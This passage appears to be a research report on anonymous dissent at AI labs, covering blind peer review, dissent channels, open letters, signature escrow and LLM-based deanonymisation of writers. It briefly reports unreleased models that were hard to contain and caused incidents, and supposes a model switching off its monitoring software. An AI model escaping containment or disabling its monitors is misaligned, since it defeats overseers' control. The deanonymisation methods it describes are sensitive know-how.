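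Six meta-analyses of 12 independent investigations found that the only reliable effect of anonymity was that people contributed more, and in particular criticised more. The extra criticism didn't make the groups perform better overall.

Jessup, Connolly and Tansik, in *Toward a Theory of Automated Group Work*, explain anonymous discussion with two ideas from social psychology. One is deindividuation, in which people who don't feel identifiable become less restrained and say things they would otherwise keep to themselves. The other is loafing, in which people make less effort because nobody can credit or blame them for the result. A lab that made a discussion anonymous might therefore hear more objections, with less work put into each.

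The meta-analyses suggest that the group's norms also matter. Anonymity could free people to point out flaws in a team that values finding them, but in a team that values shipping quickly, anonymous comments might mostly push for speed. A lab therefore can't assume that hiding names will lead people to voice caution.

Anonymity also doesn't stop people from conforming to others' opinions. In two experiments Kevin Boudreau describes, reviewers in grant competitions run by Harvard Medical School scored a proposal, then saw invented scores attributed to other, unnamed reviewers. Those who changed their scores almost always moved towards the invented ones. On average, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.75 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.43 after seeing higher ones. They couldn't have been deferring to a famous colleague, because the scores had no names attached.

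Discussion may add little even when people know each other. In a Finnish experiment that Boudreau also covers, two expert panels separately judged the same 65 grant proposals. After discussion, the panels' scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale for 26% of the proposals. Averaging the scores members gave before discussion would have reduced this to 14%. Averaging tends to shrink large differences automatically, but the two methods did equally well on another measure of agreement, so discussion did not make the panels' scores more consistent.

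Together, these two experiments give a lab good reason to collect each person's written judgment, with or without names, before anyone sees anyone else's.

### Do readers judge an argument differently without a name?

The organisers of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, tested whether knowing who wrote a paper affects its reviewers (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*). They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, and only one group saw authors' names and institutions. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

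Reviewers who saw the authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by authors from leading institutions. A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable score, a famous author would raise that to 41% and a top company to 47%. The average score was about the same whether or not reviewers saw the names, so seeing them mostly shifted approval from some authors to others.

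These figures may exaggerate the bias. Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for each paper's quality using the scores of the two reviewers who hadn't seen the names, but this measure is rough because the correlation between two such reviewers' scores was only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers in ways those scores didn't capture, some of the estimated favouritism is really a difference in quality. When bidding for papers to review, reviewers who could see names also tended to favour those from top institutions.

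Tomkins and colleagues describe another experiment that avoids the problem by using a single paper. Researchers invented a study, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors and sent it to reviewers at an orthopaedics journal. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. The British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* reports a similar conclusion from a randomised trial in ecology.

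The effect may be much smaller at today's AI conferences. After a software bug exposed authors' and reviewers' names at several conferences in November 2025, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied more than 18,000 papers submitted to ICLR, one of the largest AI conferences. ICLR hides authors' names but lets them post papers online before the review period, so the researchers treated papers posted early as effectively named. Authors from prestigious institutions got higher ratings either way, and being easy to identify widened the gap between the most and least prestigious by only 0.06 to 0.19 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

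That estimate is uncertain because authors who post early may differ from those who wait. Two other problems would make the measured effect of names smaller than the real one. Some reviewers of named papers never looked up the authors, and unposted papers aren't fully anonymous. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) calls double-blind review a probabilistic safeguard rather than a guarantee.

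The effect of reputation was largest for borderline papers. The same is probably true for dissenting memos. The writer's reputation won't matter much if the case for delaying a model is overwhelming or obviously weak, but it could matter in a close decision.

AI reviewers also favour famous names. Zhao and colleagues asked five AI models to rate 600 papers several times, changing only the description of the author. Four of the models rated papers between 0.2 and 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations than when the author was described as less established. A lab that uses a model to sort staff concerns should therefore remove names and job titles first, and give those details to a human later if they turn out to matter.

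Signing their names helps some dissenters and hurts others. A well-known researcher who stays anonymous avoids some risk but also loses influence. A junior engineer may get a fairer hearing anonymously.

### Signed dissent with protection

Some organisations ask dissenters to sign their criticism, but promise not to punish them and require somebody to consider what they say. This suits disagreements over policy, because readers can weigh the dissenter's experience and ask them questions. It also gives the dissenter a clear record of having objected.

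Since 1971, diplomats have been able to send policy objections to the leaders of the US State Department through its Dissent Channel. These messages are exempt from the review that the State Department (2026) requires for some other statements by its employees. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association, recent messages have led to new policies and changes to existing ones. Outsiders can't easily check this because the messages are still classified.

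In a better-known case, ten named officers used the channel in March 2025 to send a cable opposing the closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) credits the cable with prompting questions from Congress, and the association gave the officers an award. The government closed the agency anyway. Most USAID staff lost their jobs whether or not they had signed anything, so the case can't show whether the channel's protections work.

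Evidence on retaliation is poor. An article in the APF Reporter linked falling use of the Dissent Channel to fear of retribution, but its date is unclear, so it may describe an earlier period.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a more structured system. Employees who help write or review a document can formally refuse to agree with it, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled on a position, they can challenge it with a "differing professional opinion". The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* encourages staff to speak "without fear of reprisal". Objections can reach the people in charge, as when staff told the agency's commissioners in a 2025 paper on inspections that they had considered a colleague's non-concurrence.

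People use these two processes about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), while the agency makes thousands of decisions. This could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, as the agency encourages them to do, or that many keep quiet out of fear, and the count alone can't show which.

A non-concurrence used to take 59 working days, and the agency aimed to resolve a differing professional opinion in 135 but sometimes took longer. In March 2026 it cut the targets to 11–15 working days for a non-concurrence and 11–21 for a differing professional opinion. Staff handling a case now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, had also recommended faster handling and matching the response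 to the safety stakes.

The old timetable would have been too slow for most AI releases, since a model could be in public use before anyone answered the objection. The new targets of roughly two to four weeks are more realistic. But the agency had tried the new process on only two cases, both non-concurrences, before introducing it. It was also responding to a law and an executive order that pressed it to work more efficiently. A senior official said reviews would be just as thorough, but two cases are too few to show that.

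If a lab used the screening tool, a manager responsible for the release date shouldn't rank the objections, because whoever ranks them decides how much attention each one gets.

Both agencies have a formal way to object to a decision that breaks no rule, which most AI labs lack. The Dissent Channel is reserved for disagreements about policy. One diplomat has complained in The Foreign Service Journal that it doesn't cover other matters, such as how the department treats its staff.

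### Would these results hold in a debate over a model release?

The UAI trial is the closest match because its participants were AI researchers making technical judgments in small groups, with a moderator who knew their names. A lab could copy this by having someone outside the release team moderate an anonymous discussion. The moderator could confirm that every participant had relevant knowledge and privately ask a participant for evidence.

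Signing criticism would probably soften it more at a lab than it did in the trials of signed reviews. A reviewer who offends an author risks an awkward encounter or a hostile review in return, while an employee who offends an executive risks their job. But hiding names may achieve less at a lab, because colleagues who have argued about a model for months can recognise each other's views, whereas reviewers often don't know each other. No trial shows which of these differences matters more.

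Lab staff also have a stake in the outcome, unlike a journal reviewer judging a stranger's paper. A delayed release could reduce the value of an employee's shares or help a rival team get more computing power. Anonymity hides these interests from readers. The moderator could ask participants to declare them privately, then tell the group how many people had a conflict of interest.

Journals also invite their critics, while a dissenter at a lab often has to volunteer, so the refusal rates from the BMJ trials are hard to apply to labs. A lab could remove this difference by asking everyone with relevant expertise for a judgment before each release, so that nobody would stand out by giving one. Kevin Boudreau's review suggests choosing these people carefully. Across 52 field experiments, changes to procedure often altered reviewers' behavior but seldom their judgments, which depended much more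 on who the reviewers were and what they knew.

A lab could also measure whether anonymous criticism is more accurate, which journals can't do because nobody can say for certain whether a paper deserved rejection. Many objections to a release contain a prediction that can be checked, such as "users will get around this safeguard within a month". Before a release, the lab could randomly assign staff to make such predictions under their own names or anonymously, then compare the two groups' accuracy. It would have to exclude predictions it had acted on, because a warning that leads to a fix will look wrong afterwards.

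## How have AI lab staff dissented together without all giving their names?

Since 2024, AI lab staff have published open letters on which some signers give their names and others show only their employer. The first had 13 signers and the largest more than 1,300. Staff have also taken concerns to journalists who don't publish their names. Both methods attract attention, but it is hard to find a lab that changed a decision because of them. OpenAI may have done so when it tightened a military contract in March 2026, but customers were deleting ChatGPT at the same time, which may also explain the change.

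### The Right to Warn letter

Six of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 hid their names. All six had worked at OpenAI, and four still did. The only current lab employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. So four of the five current employees hid their names, compared with two of the eight former ones. We would expect this if people mainly fear their present employer, although leaving doesn't remove every risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the named signers, had risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*

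The signers asked labs for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means that staff could check that the process hides their identity. In return, they accepted that staff should use such a process before going public. Until one existed, they wanted staff to remain free to go public.

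OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline dated from April, and the letter can't have caused either measure. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, so the hotline wasn't the independent route the signers wanted. OpenAI's promise not to enforce its non-disparagement clause also came before the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

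The letter's later influence is easier to see in politics than at the labs. Grassley cited it when he wrote to OpenAI about its non-disclosure agreements, and he later introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. AIWI says in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced that bill and California's SB 53, and in another that the direct link is unknown. The second statement is safer. Kokotajlo also used his own name, so even a proven link wouldn't show what the unnamed signers achieved. Their main contribution was to tell readers that some current OpenAI employees agreed, which none of the named signers could show.

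### Amazon's unnamed signers

In late November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Andy Jassy, about the company's rush to build AI. The text is in *AI Open Letter*, from AECJ, a group of Amazon staff who campaign on climate. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI* (Paoli, 2025) describes the signers as unnamed, with jobs ranging from Whole Foods cashier to IT support technician. They wanted renewable power for every data centre, a say in how the company uses AI, and a pledge to keep its AI out of violence, surveillance and mass deportation.

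Amazon employs about 1.53 million people, so the description "a Whole Foods cashier" reveals almost nothing about who signed. It also gives readers little reason to trust the signer about how an AI model behaves, though a cashier may know a lot about how automation affects their own job. About one employee in 1,500 signed, and Paoli doesn't mention any check on whether the signers worked at Amazon. AECJ counted its 4,000 outside supporters separately, so the staff total doesn't include people who openly signed as outsiders.

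Amazon made no concessions, called the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false", and listed its investments in nuclear and renewable energy.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its models, but Anthropic refused to permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and staff at both companies signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses.

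The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of Thursday 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, about half of them unnamed. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported nearly 900 by 10 March, roughly 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI.

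The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. Engadget says all the signers were verified as current employees, but neither it nor Axios explains how the organisers verified them or what they did with the evidence. If half of the final signers hid their names, the organisers handled the identities of about 450 people who didn't want their employers to identify them. Deleting each record after checking it would protect signers from a later hack or court order. But signers would have to trust the organisers to find every copy, and Blind's forgotten test system shows how easily a company can miss one.

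Readers can look up the named signers. If those people are real, the organisers' checks probably work, though an impostor would be more likely to sign anonymously. An independent auditor could get better evidence by picking 20 unnamed signers at random and confirming their jobs in confidence. If all 20 were genuine, readers could be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the unnamed signatures were false. Only those 20 would have to identify themselves to the auditor.

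### What OpenAI and Google did next

On Friday 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", although the company said its safeguards ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 2 March, OpenAI announced extra wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

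OpenAI therefore changed a decision in the direction the signers wanted, within days of their letter. But customers were also pressing it to change, and uninstalls of ChatGPT had jumped by 295% in a day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026), Altman admitted that the rush to sign had looked bad. Staff may have helped to change his mind, but nobody can separate their influence from that of customers, let alone isolate the effect of the unnamed signatures.

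Google had about eight times as many signers and conceded less. On 27 April, more than 580 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that two-thirds gave their names and the rest asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Google signed a classified deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

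Google's contract says its AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks this is weaker than OpenAI's wording. Google pulled out of a $100 million contest to build voice controls for drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* dates that withdrawal to 11 February, before either letter, so it wasn't a concession to the signers.

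Google staff had more success in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract expire. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) looks at why staff now have less influence. A former employee who resigned over Maven blames layoffs and says that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. An unnamed Google DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues hadn't heard of the April letter, so anonymity couldn't have helped them join it. Maven was also worth only a few million dollars, so giving it up cost Google very little.

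### When the chief executive signs too

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers, and says both companies officially endorsed the letter. The number of signers passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later quoted a total of 1,324.

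People could sign this letter without giving their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signer list from the first day, lists 867 named signers and 267 unnamed ones (24% of the total), with entries such as "Anonymous — Meta". The named group also seems to include a pseudonym, since "Roon" of OpenAI is better known as an online persona.

Surprisingly, many people hid their names on a letter their own bosses had signed. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse or worried about a future employer, but the list doesn't include reasons. The anonymous option could also protect people who didn't want to sign. Anthropic staff accounted for 533 of the signatures, and a manager could see who was missing from a fully named list. With a quarter of the signers unnamed, a missing name doesn't prove that someone refused.

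Fewer people hid their names on the July letter than on "We Will Not Be Divided", which fits the idea that management's support makes signing safer. But the two letters also attracted different people. OpenAI's signers rose from about 100 in February to 330 on the first day in July, while Google's fell from about 800 to 191. A letter's subject seems to strongly affect who signs it, and signatures on a letter that management supports are little evidence of how many staff would openly oppose management.

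By late November, Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. He had signed the July letter himself, so the proposal shows that he held to his views, not that the letter changed them.

| Letter | Signers | Names hidden | Who checked employment | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | 6 | Unclear | OpenAI pointed to measures it already had |
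| Amazon letter, November 2025 | Over 1,000 | All, according to Paoli | Unclear | Amazon rejected the climate claim |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 900 | About half, when the count was 450 | The organisers | OpenAI tightened its contract; Google later signed one |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Over 580 | A third | Unclear | Google signed the deal that day |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | 24% | Unclear | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

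### Going through journalists

Lab staff who want to disclose something specific more often go to a reporter. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and selected six named and 16 anonymous ones. The named cases unfolded over years, some over most of a decade. The anonymous ones all reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, and AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure.

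That may well be right, but these cases were selected from public sources, so they leave out everyone whose story was never published. AIWI also didn't ask the companies to corroborate the accounts. AIWI says that in each anonymous case the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem, but this is hard to judge from news reports, which rarely cover channels that work.

Some of these disclosures were much easier for readers to check than others. In August 2025, reporters revealed a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A company can confirm or deny that a document is genuine, so it hardly matters who leaked it. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies afterwards, and the Senate opened an investigation. The leak would probably have had the same effect if the leaker had given their name, although they might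 not have been willing to do so.

Four months earlier, insiders had said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. Without a document to check, readers had to trust the journalists' judgement of who the insiders were and what they could have seen.

AIWI finds that all six named cases led to some change at the company concerned. This doesn't show that giving a name makes a disclosure more effective, because those cases have had longer to produce results, and a case is more likely to become well known if something came of it.

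Mills's November 2026 article combines anonymous testimony with facts that anyone can check. Her sources said the latest unreleased models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Readers could confirm that unreleased models had caused public incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic's alignment lead had publicly warned in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

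They couldn't tell how many of the two dozen or more sources worked at each company, or how many held each view. Some of the people who described the debates were outside the companies. Two dozen people also can't show what share of staff at firms with thousands of employees think the models are too dangerous to release. A survey of all staff could show this, particularly one with the hard garbling described earlier.

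OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company denied that the debates took place. Anthropic's point about internal models is also a fair objection to staff who would keep the strongest models inside the company, since a model can escape or cause harm there too. Both companies described steps they had already taken, so the article didn't prompt those steps.

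### Why staff wait for each other

The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They were describing rival companies, but colleagues at a single lab can have the same problem. Each person may privately object to a release, see nobody else objecting and conclude that they are alone.

Suppose 58 researchers at a lab all think a model is too dangerous to release. They differ only in how many others must sign a public letter before they will sign it too.

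| Researchers (invented example) | Will sign by name if at least this many others do |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 25 |
| 15 | 50 |

If the organisers collect signatures in public, the first eight people sign and then nobody else does, because everyone in the next group will sign only once there are ten names. The lab's managers see eight objectors, and so do the 50 researchers who agree with them. If two more people had been willing to go first, the next 15 would have joined, then the next 20, and the letter would have reached 45 names. A widely shared opinion can therefore look like a fringe one because a few too few people were willing to sign early.

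Letting people sign a letter anonymously may help it gather signatures early, because hesitant people can add to the total before they are ready to be named. This works only if colleagues believe the unnamed signers are real and feel less alone because of them. Anonymous entries won't reassure them if one person could have typed them all.

A published total can also create common knowledge, which a private poll can't. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Fifty researchers might each suspect that their colleagues are worried, but once they have all seen the same list, each can act knowing that the others have seen it too. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed Pacing the Frontier because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate.

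### Collecting signatures in private first

An information escrow holds a complaint and releases it only when a set condition is met, so that nobody has to be the first to come forward. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the idea in 2012. In a leading example, a victim of sexual harassment could deposit a complaint that would go forward only if somebody else accused the same person. Callisto, an American nonprofit, built such a matching system for survivors of sexual assault at universities.

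A letter could work in a similar way.

1. The organisers publish the text and a deadline, and check that each signer works at the lab.
2. Each signer privately states how many other names they need to see beside their own.
3. At the deadline, the service finds the largest group of people whose conditions can all be met together.
4. It publishes those names at the same moment and deletes the rest.

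In the invented lab, that group is all 58 researchers, since each would appear beside 57 others, enough even for those who wanted 50. The result is 58 names instead of eight, though the people and their fears are the same.

"Pacing the Frontier" had a similar effect, though no one has reported that it set a formal condition. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, so most of its signers never had to appear on a short public list. "We Will Not Be Divided" was already public when it had 200 signatures. The two letters differed in too many other ways to show whether collecting signatures privately brought in more people.

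Good data on escrow are scarce in general. Comparing people who use an escrow service with people who don't would be misleading, because those who seek one out are probably already more inclined to report. A fairer test would randomly offer some workplaces escrow and others ordinary reporting.

Escrow also creates a list of signers that an employer would want to see. A manager could deposit a false signature to push the total over the threshold and expose everyone else. Proof of employment and one-per-person tags would limit a manager to one false signature, and the service could ask everyone to confirm before it published their names. Staff also need to know what happens if the letter falls short. If 190 people sign and the threshold is 200, deleting everything would hide a substantial protest. The service could instead publish the verified total without names, if signers had agreed to this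 in advance.

### When only one person has seen the problem

Thresholds suit opinions that many people share, but they can keep a report hidden if few people witnessed the problem. The garment factory survey found that victims of harassment are often isolated, so a second complaint may never come. A lab could face the same problem if a manager altered a test result and only one engineer noticed.

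The table shows how much difference a rule requiring two reports would make if each person who knows about a problem had a 30% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do.

| People who know | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 25 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Requiring two reports barely reduces the chance that anyone hears about a problem when 25 people know of it, but cuts that chance from 66% to 22% when only three know. Escrow might make each person more willing to report, but with three witnesses it would have to double each one's chance of reporting, from 30% to 60%, just to make up for the rule, and with a single witness no increase would be enough.

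Waiting is also dangerous when a model is already in use. The engineer may feel they have done their duty by depositing the report, while the lab carries on as before. An escrow service could reduce this danger by letting depositors release their own reports at any time and regularly reminding them that nobody has acted. It could also give them a dated receipt, like the strip NASA returns to pilots.

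If only one engineer saw a model switch off its monitoring software, that engineer should therefore report it at once, ideally through a two-way inbox where an investigator can ask for the logs. If the lab decides to release the model anyway, the engineer's colleagues can judge that decision too, and a threshold letter would give them a safer way to object together.

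## Can an anonymous speaker be identified anyway?

An anonymous speaker can often be identified, especially by an employer. A report may contain details that only a few people knew, and its prose can resemble one person's other writing. Devices and websites leave records, and whoever holds the reporters' names can lose control of them. Language models have made it much cheaper to search a text for clues. In an experiment published in February 2026, an AI agent correctly named two-thirds of a group of internet users from their posts, for a few dollars per person. Those users were easier to identify than most people who want to stay anonymous, but an employer has staff messages and file records that the researchers lacked.

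### Clues in what people write

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 338 people who linked to their LinkedIn pages from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and account handles, but left in details such as institutions and interests. They then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer, so about 90% of the answers it gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

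The team also tested the agent on interviews that had been partly redacted to hide the speakers' identities. Anthropic had published 125 of these, in which scientists discussed how they used AI. The agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and offered names for 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct (82%), but they had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain. Scientists are easy to identify this way because their projects are distinctive and they publish under their own names. An engineer takes a similar risk by describing an experiment that later appears in a lab's published research.

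A larger test searched in the opposite direction, from 987 LinkedIn profiles to each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Set so that 99% of its answers were right, the method found 45.1% of the people. An older method, which compares attributes such as cities, companies and programming languages, found 0.1%.

A larger pool of candidates protected people surprisingly little. With 90% of its answers right, the new method identified 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The amount people had written mattered much more. In another test, the researchers divided Reddit users' film reviews into two sets and tried to match them. Again with 90% of answers right, they matched 3% of the people who had discussed only one film in both sets and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

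A single short report gives an investigator much less to work with than years of posts. But a reporter who answers questions through a two-way inbox writes more each time, and the answers are often more specific than the original report, so brief, factual replies are safer than long explanations.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test profiles were probably easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages may never have cared about anonymity. They expect the method to identify fewer people in real use but argue that it shouldn't make more wrong guesses. Even if they are right, each answer would be less reliable. If the agent made the same 25 mistakes about a more careful group and named only 50 people correctly, the share of right answers would fall from 90% to 67%. But AI models have improved since the experiment, so current ones can probably infer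 more from the same text.

### Clues in how people write

That experiment relied mainly on facts people had mentioned. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether AI models could recognise her prose. She gave Anthropic's then-new Claude Opus 4.7 125 words from an unpublished draft about a foreign television series, and it named her as the most likely author, according to The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Claude also named Piper when a friend ran the test on his own computer, so her account probably hadn't revealed her identity.

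Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a passage of a fantasy novel. The subject matter may have helped in some cases. Piper points out that the first passage was obviously the start of a political column, which considerably narrowed the possible authors.

Other writers who repeated the test got mixed results. Three leading models named one blogger from short unpublished passages but failed on application essays from 2003. Another person got four right answers and four wrong ones, and suspected that the subject matter explained the right ones. The people the models named had generally published a lot, so the models had probably been trained on their writing.

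Claude couldn't identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. But when she gave it one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, both close friends of the person who wrote them. Piper suggests that people pick up habits of style from those around them. At a lab, a model might identify the right team but name the wrong person on it.

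A model's explanation for its guess can make this worse. Piper found that the explanations were often "absolute nonsense", even when the name was right. A manager who reads a confident explanation of why a report sounds like a particular engineer may treat it as evidence, although the model may have invented it after guessing.

Having published little protects a speaker less from an employer than from a stranger, because a lab holds years of emails, chat messages and design documents from everyone on its staff and can compare a report with each person's writing. Piper expected that within a year or two, companies would be able to paste a detailed anonymous review from a site such as Glassdoor into an AI model and learn which former employee wrote it.

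### Searching for who knew

An employer can look for people who had access to the facts instead of analysing the prose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises a report by The Information, OpenAI's security team does this with a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team gives the text to the model, which looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who could see them.

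The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The method could easily mislead investigators, because a source who heard the facts secondhand might not be on the resulting list.

The search would probably work better against someone who leaks repeatedly. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, and one person is the source for two news stories. The facts in the first story appeared in a channel with 200 members, and those in the second appeared in a channel with 100. If the two memberships were unrelated, only about ten people would belong to both. Colleagues share many channels, so the overlap would be larger, but a third story could reduce the number of suspects further.

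AIWI dates the disclosure of the tool to February 2026 and sees it as a way to deter future leaks as well as trace past ones. Even an inaccurate tool can deter staff if they think it might be accurate. AI also helped catch an OpenAI engineer accused of secretly recording at the company's headquarters, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. That case concerns alleged spying, but a company can use the same records to look for a whistleblower.

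An employee who is identified can lose their job even when the recipient works on safety. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says they broke its rules for handling such material, CBS News reports in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. An employee may see a disclosure as a safety warning while the company sees it as a breach of confidentiality, and SB 53 doesn't clearly protect reports to outside organisations.

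### How much does a match prove?

Suppose a lab runs a writing-style test on everyone who could have written an anonymous report. The test flags the real author 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of other people. This sounds accurate, but the chance that a flagged person wrote the report depends heavily on how many people the lab tests. If *n* people are equally likely to be the author, the chance is:

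0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01 × (*n* − 1))

| People who could be the author (invented example) | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the author |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (all staff) | 20 | 4% |
| 200 (safety researchers) | 2 | 31% |
| 25 (people with access to the result) | 0.24 | 79% |
| 3 (people who opened the file) | 0.02 | 98% |

A lab that punished everyone the test flagged among 2,000 staff would punish about 20 people who had written nothing. A more careful employer would use the test to narrow its search from 2,000 names to about 21. If only one of those 21 people had access to the disclosed test result, that person would be in serious trouble. A 4% match therefore offers little safety when the employer has other records.

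The 79% figure is also uncertain, because it assumes that the test can tell close colleagues apart as well as it can strangers, and Piper's experience suggests otherwise. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of the author's teammates instead of 1%, a flagged person among the 25 would have only a 27% chance of being the author.

The author may not be among the 25, because someone outside the group could have heard about the result. If there were only an even chance that one of the 25 wrote the report, a person flagged by the original test would have a 65% chance of being the author. Lermen and colleagues account for the same kind of uncertainty. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, one version of their method could find about 9% of identifiable people, with 90% of its answers right, by answering only when it was very confident. An employer could do the same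 and accept that it would usually fail to find the author.

Staff who are falsely identified may not know why their careers have stalled. Before acting on a match, a lab should at least have to find independent evidence and let the person answer it. Neither step would protect a reporter the lab had correctly identified.

### Technical traces

A website can reveal information about its anonymous users however carefully they write. Economics Job Market Rumors is an anonymous forum where economists discuss jobs and one another. Researchers found a weakness in how the site generated a username for each post, and used it to recover the network addresses behind 66% of posts, as Lermen and colleagues recount. A network address usually identifies a connection rather than a person, but it can show that someone posted from a particular university or company.

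Documents can contain similar clues. A company could send each recipient a slightly different version of a memo, so that an exact quotation would reveal whose copy leaked. A reporter can reduce that risk by describing a document instead of attaching it, but a description is weaker evidence. Giving the original to an investigator they trust, who promises not to publish or forward it, may be a better compromise.

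### When the keeper of the names fails

OpenReview runs the peer review systems of many AI conferences and normally hides reviewers' names from authors. In November 2025, a software bug let outsiders retrieve the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee each paper's reviews).

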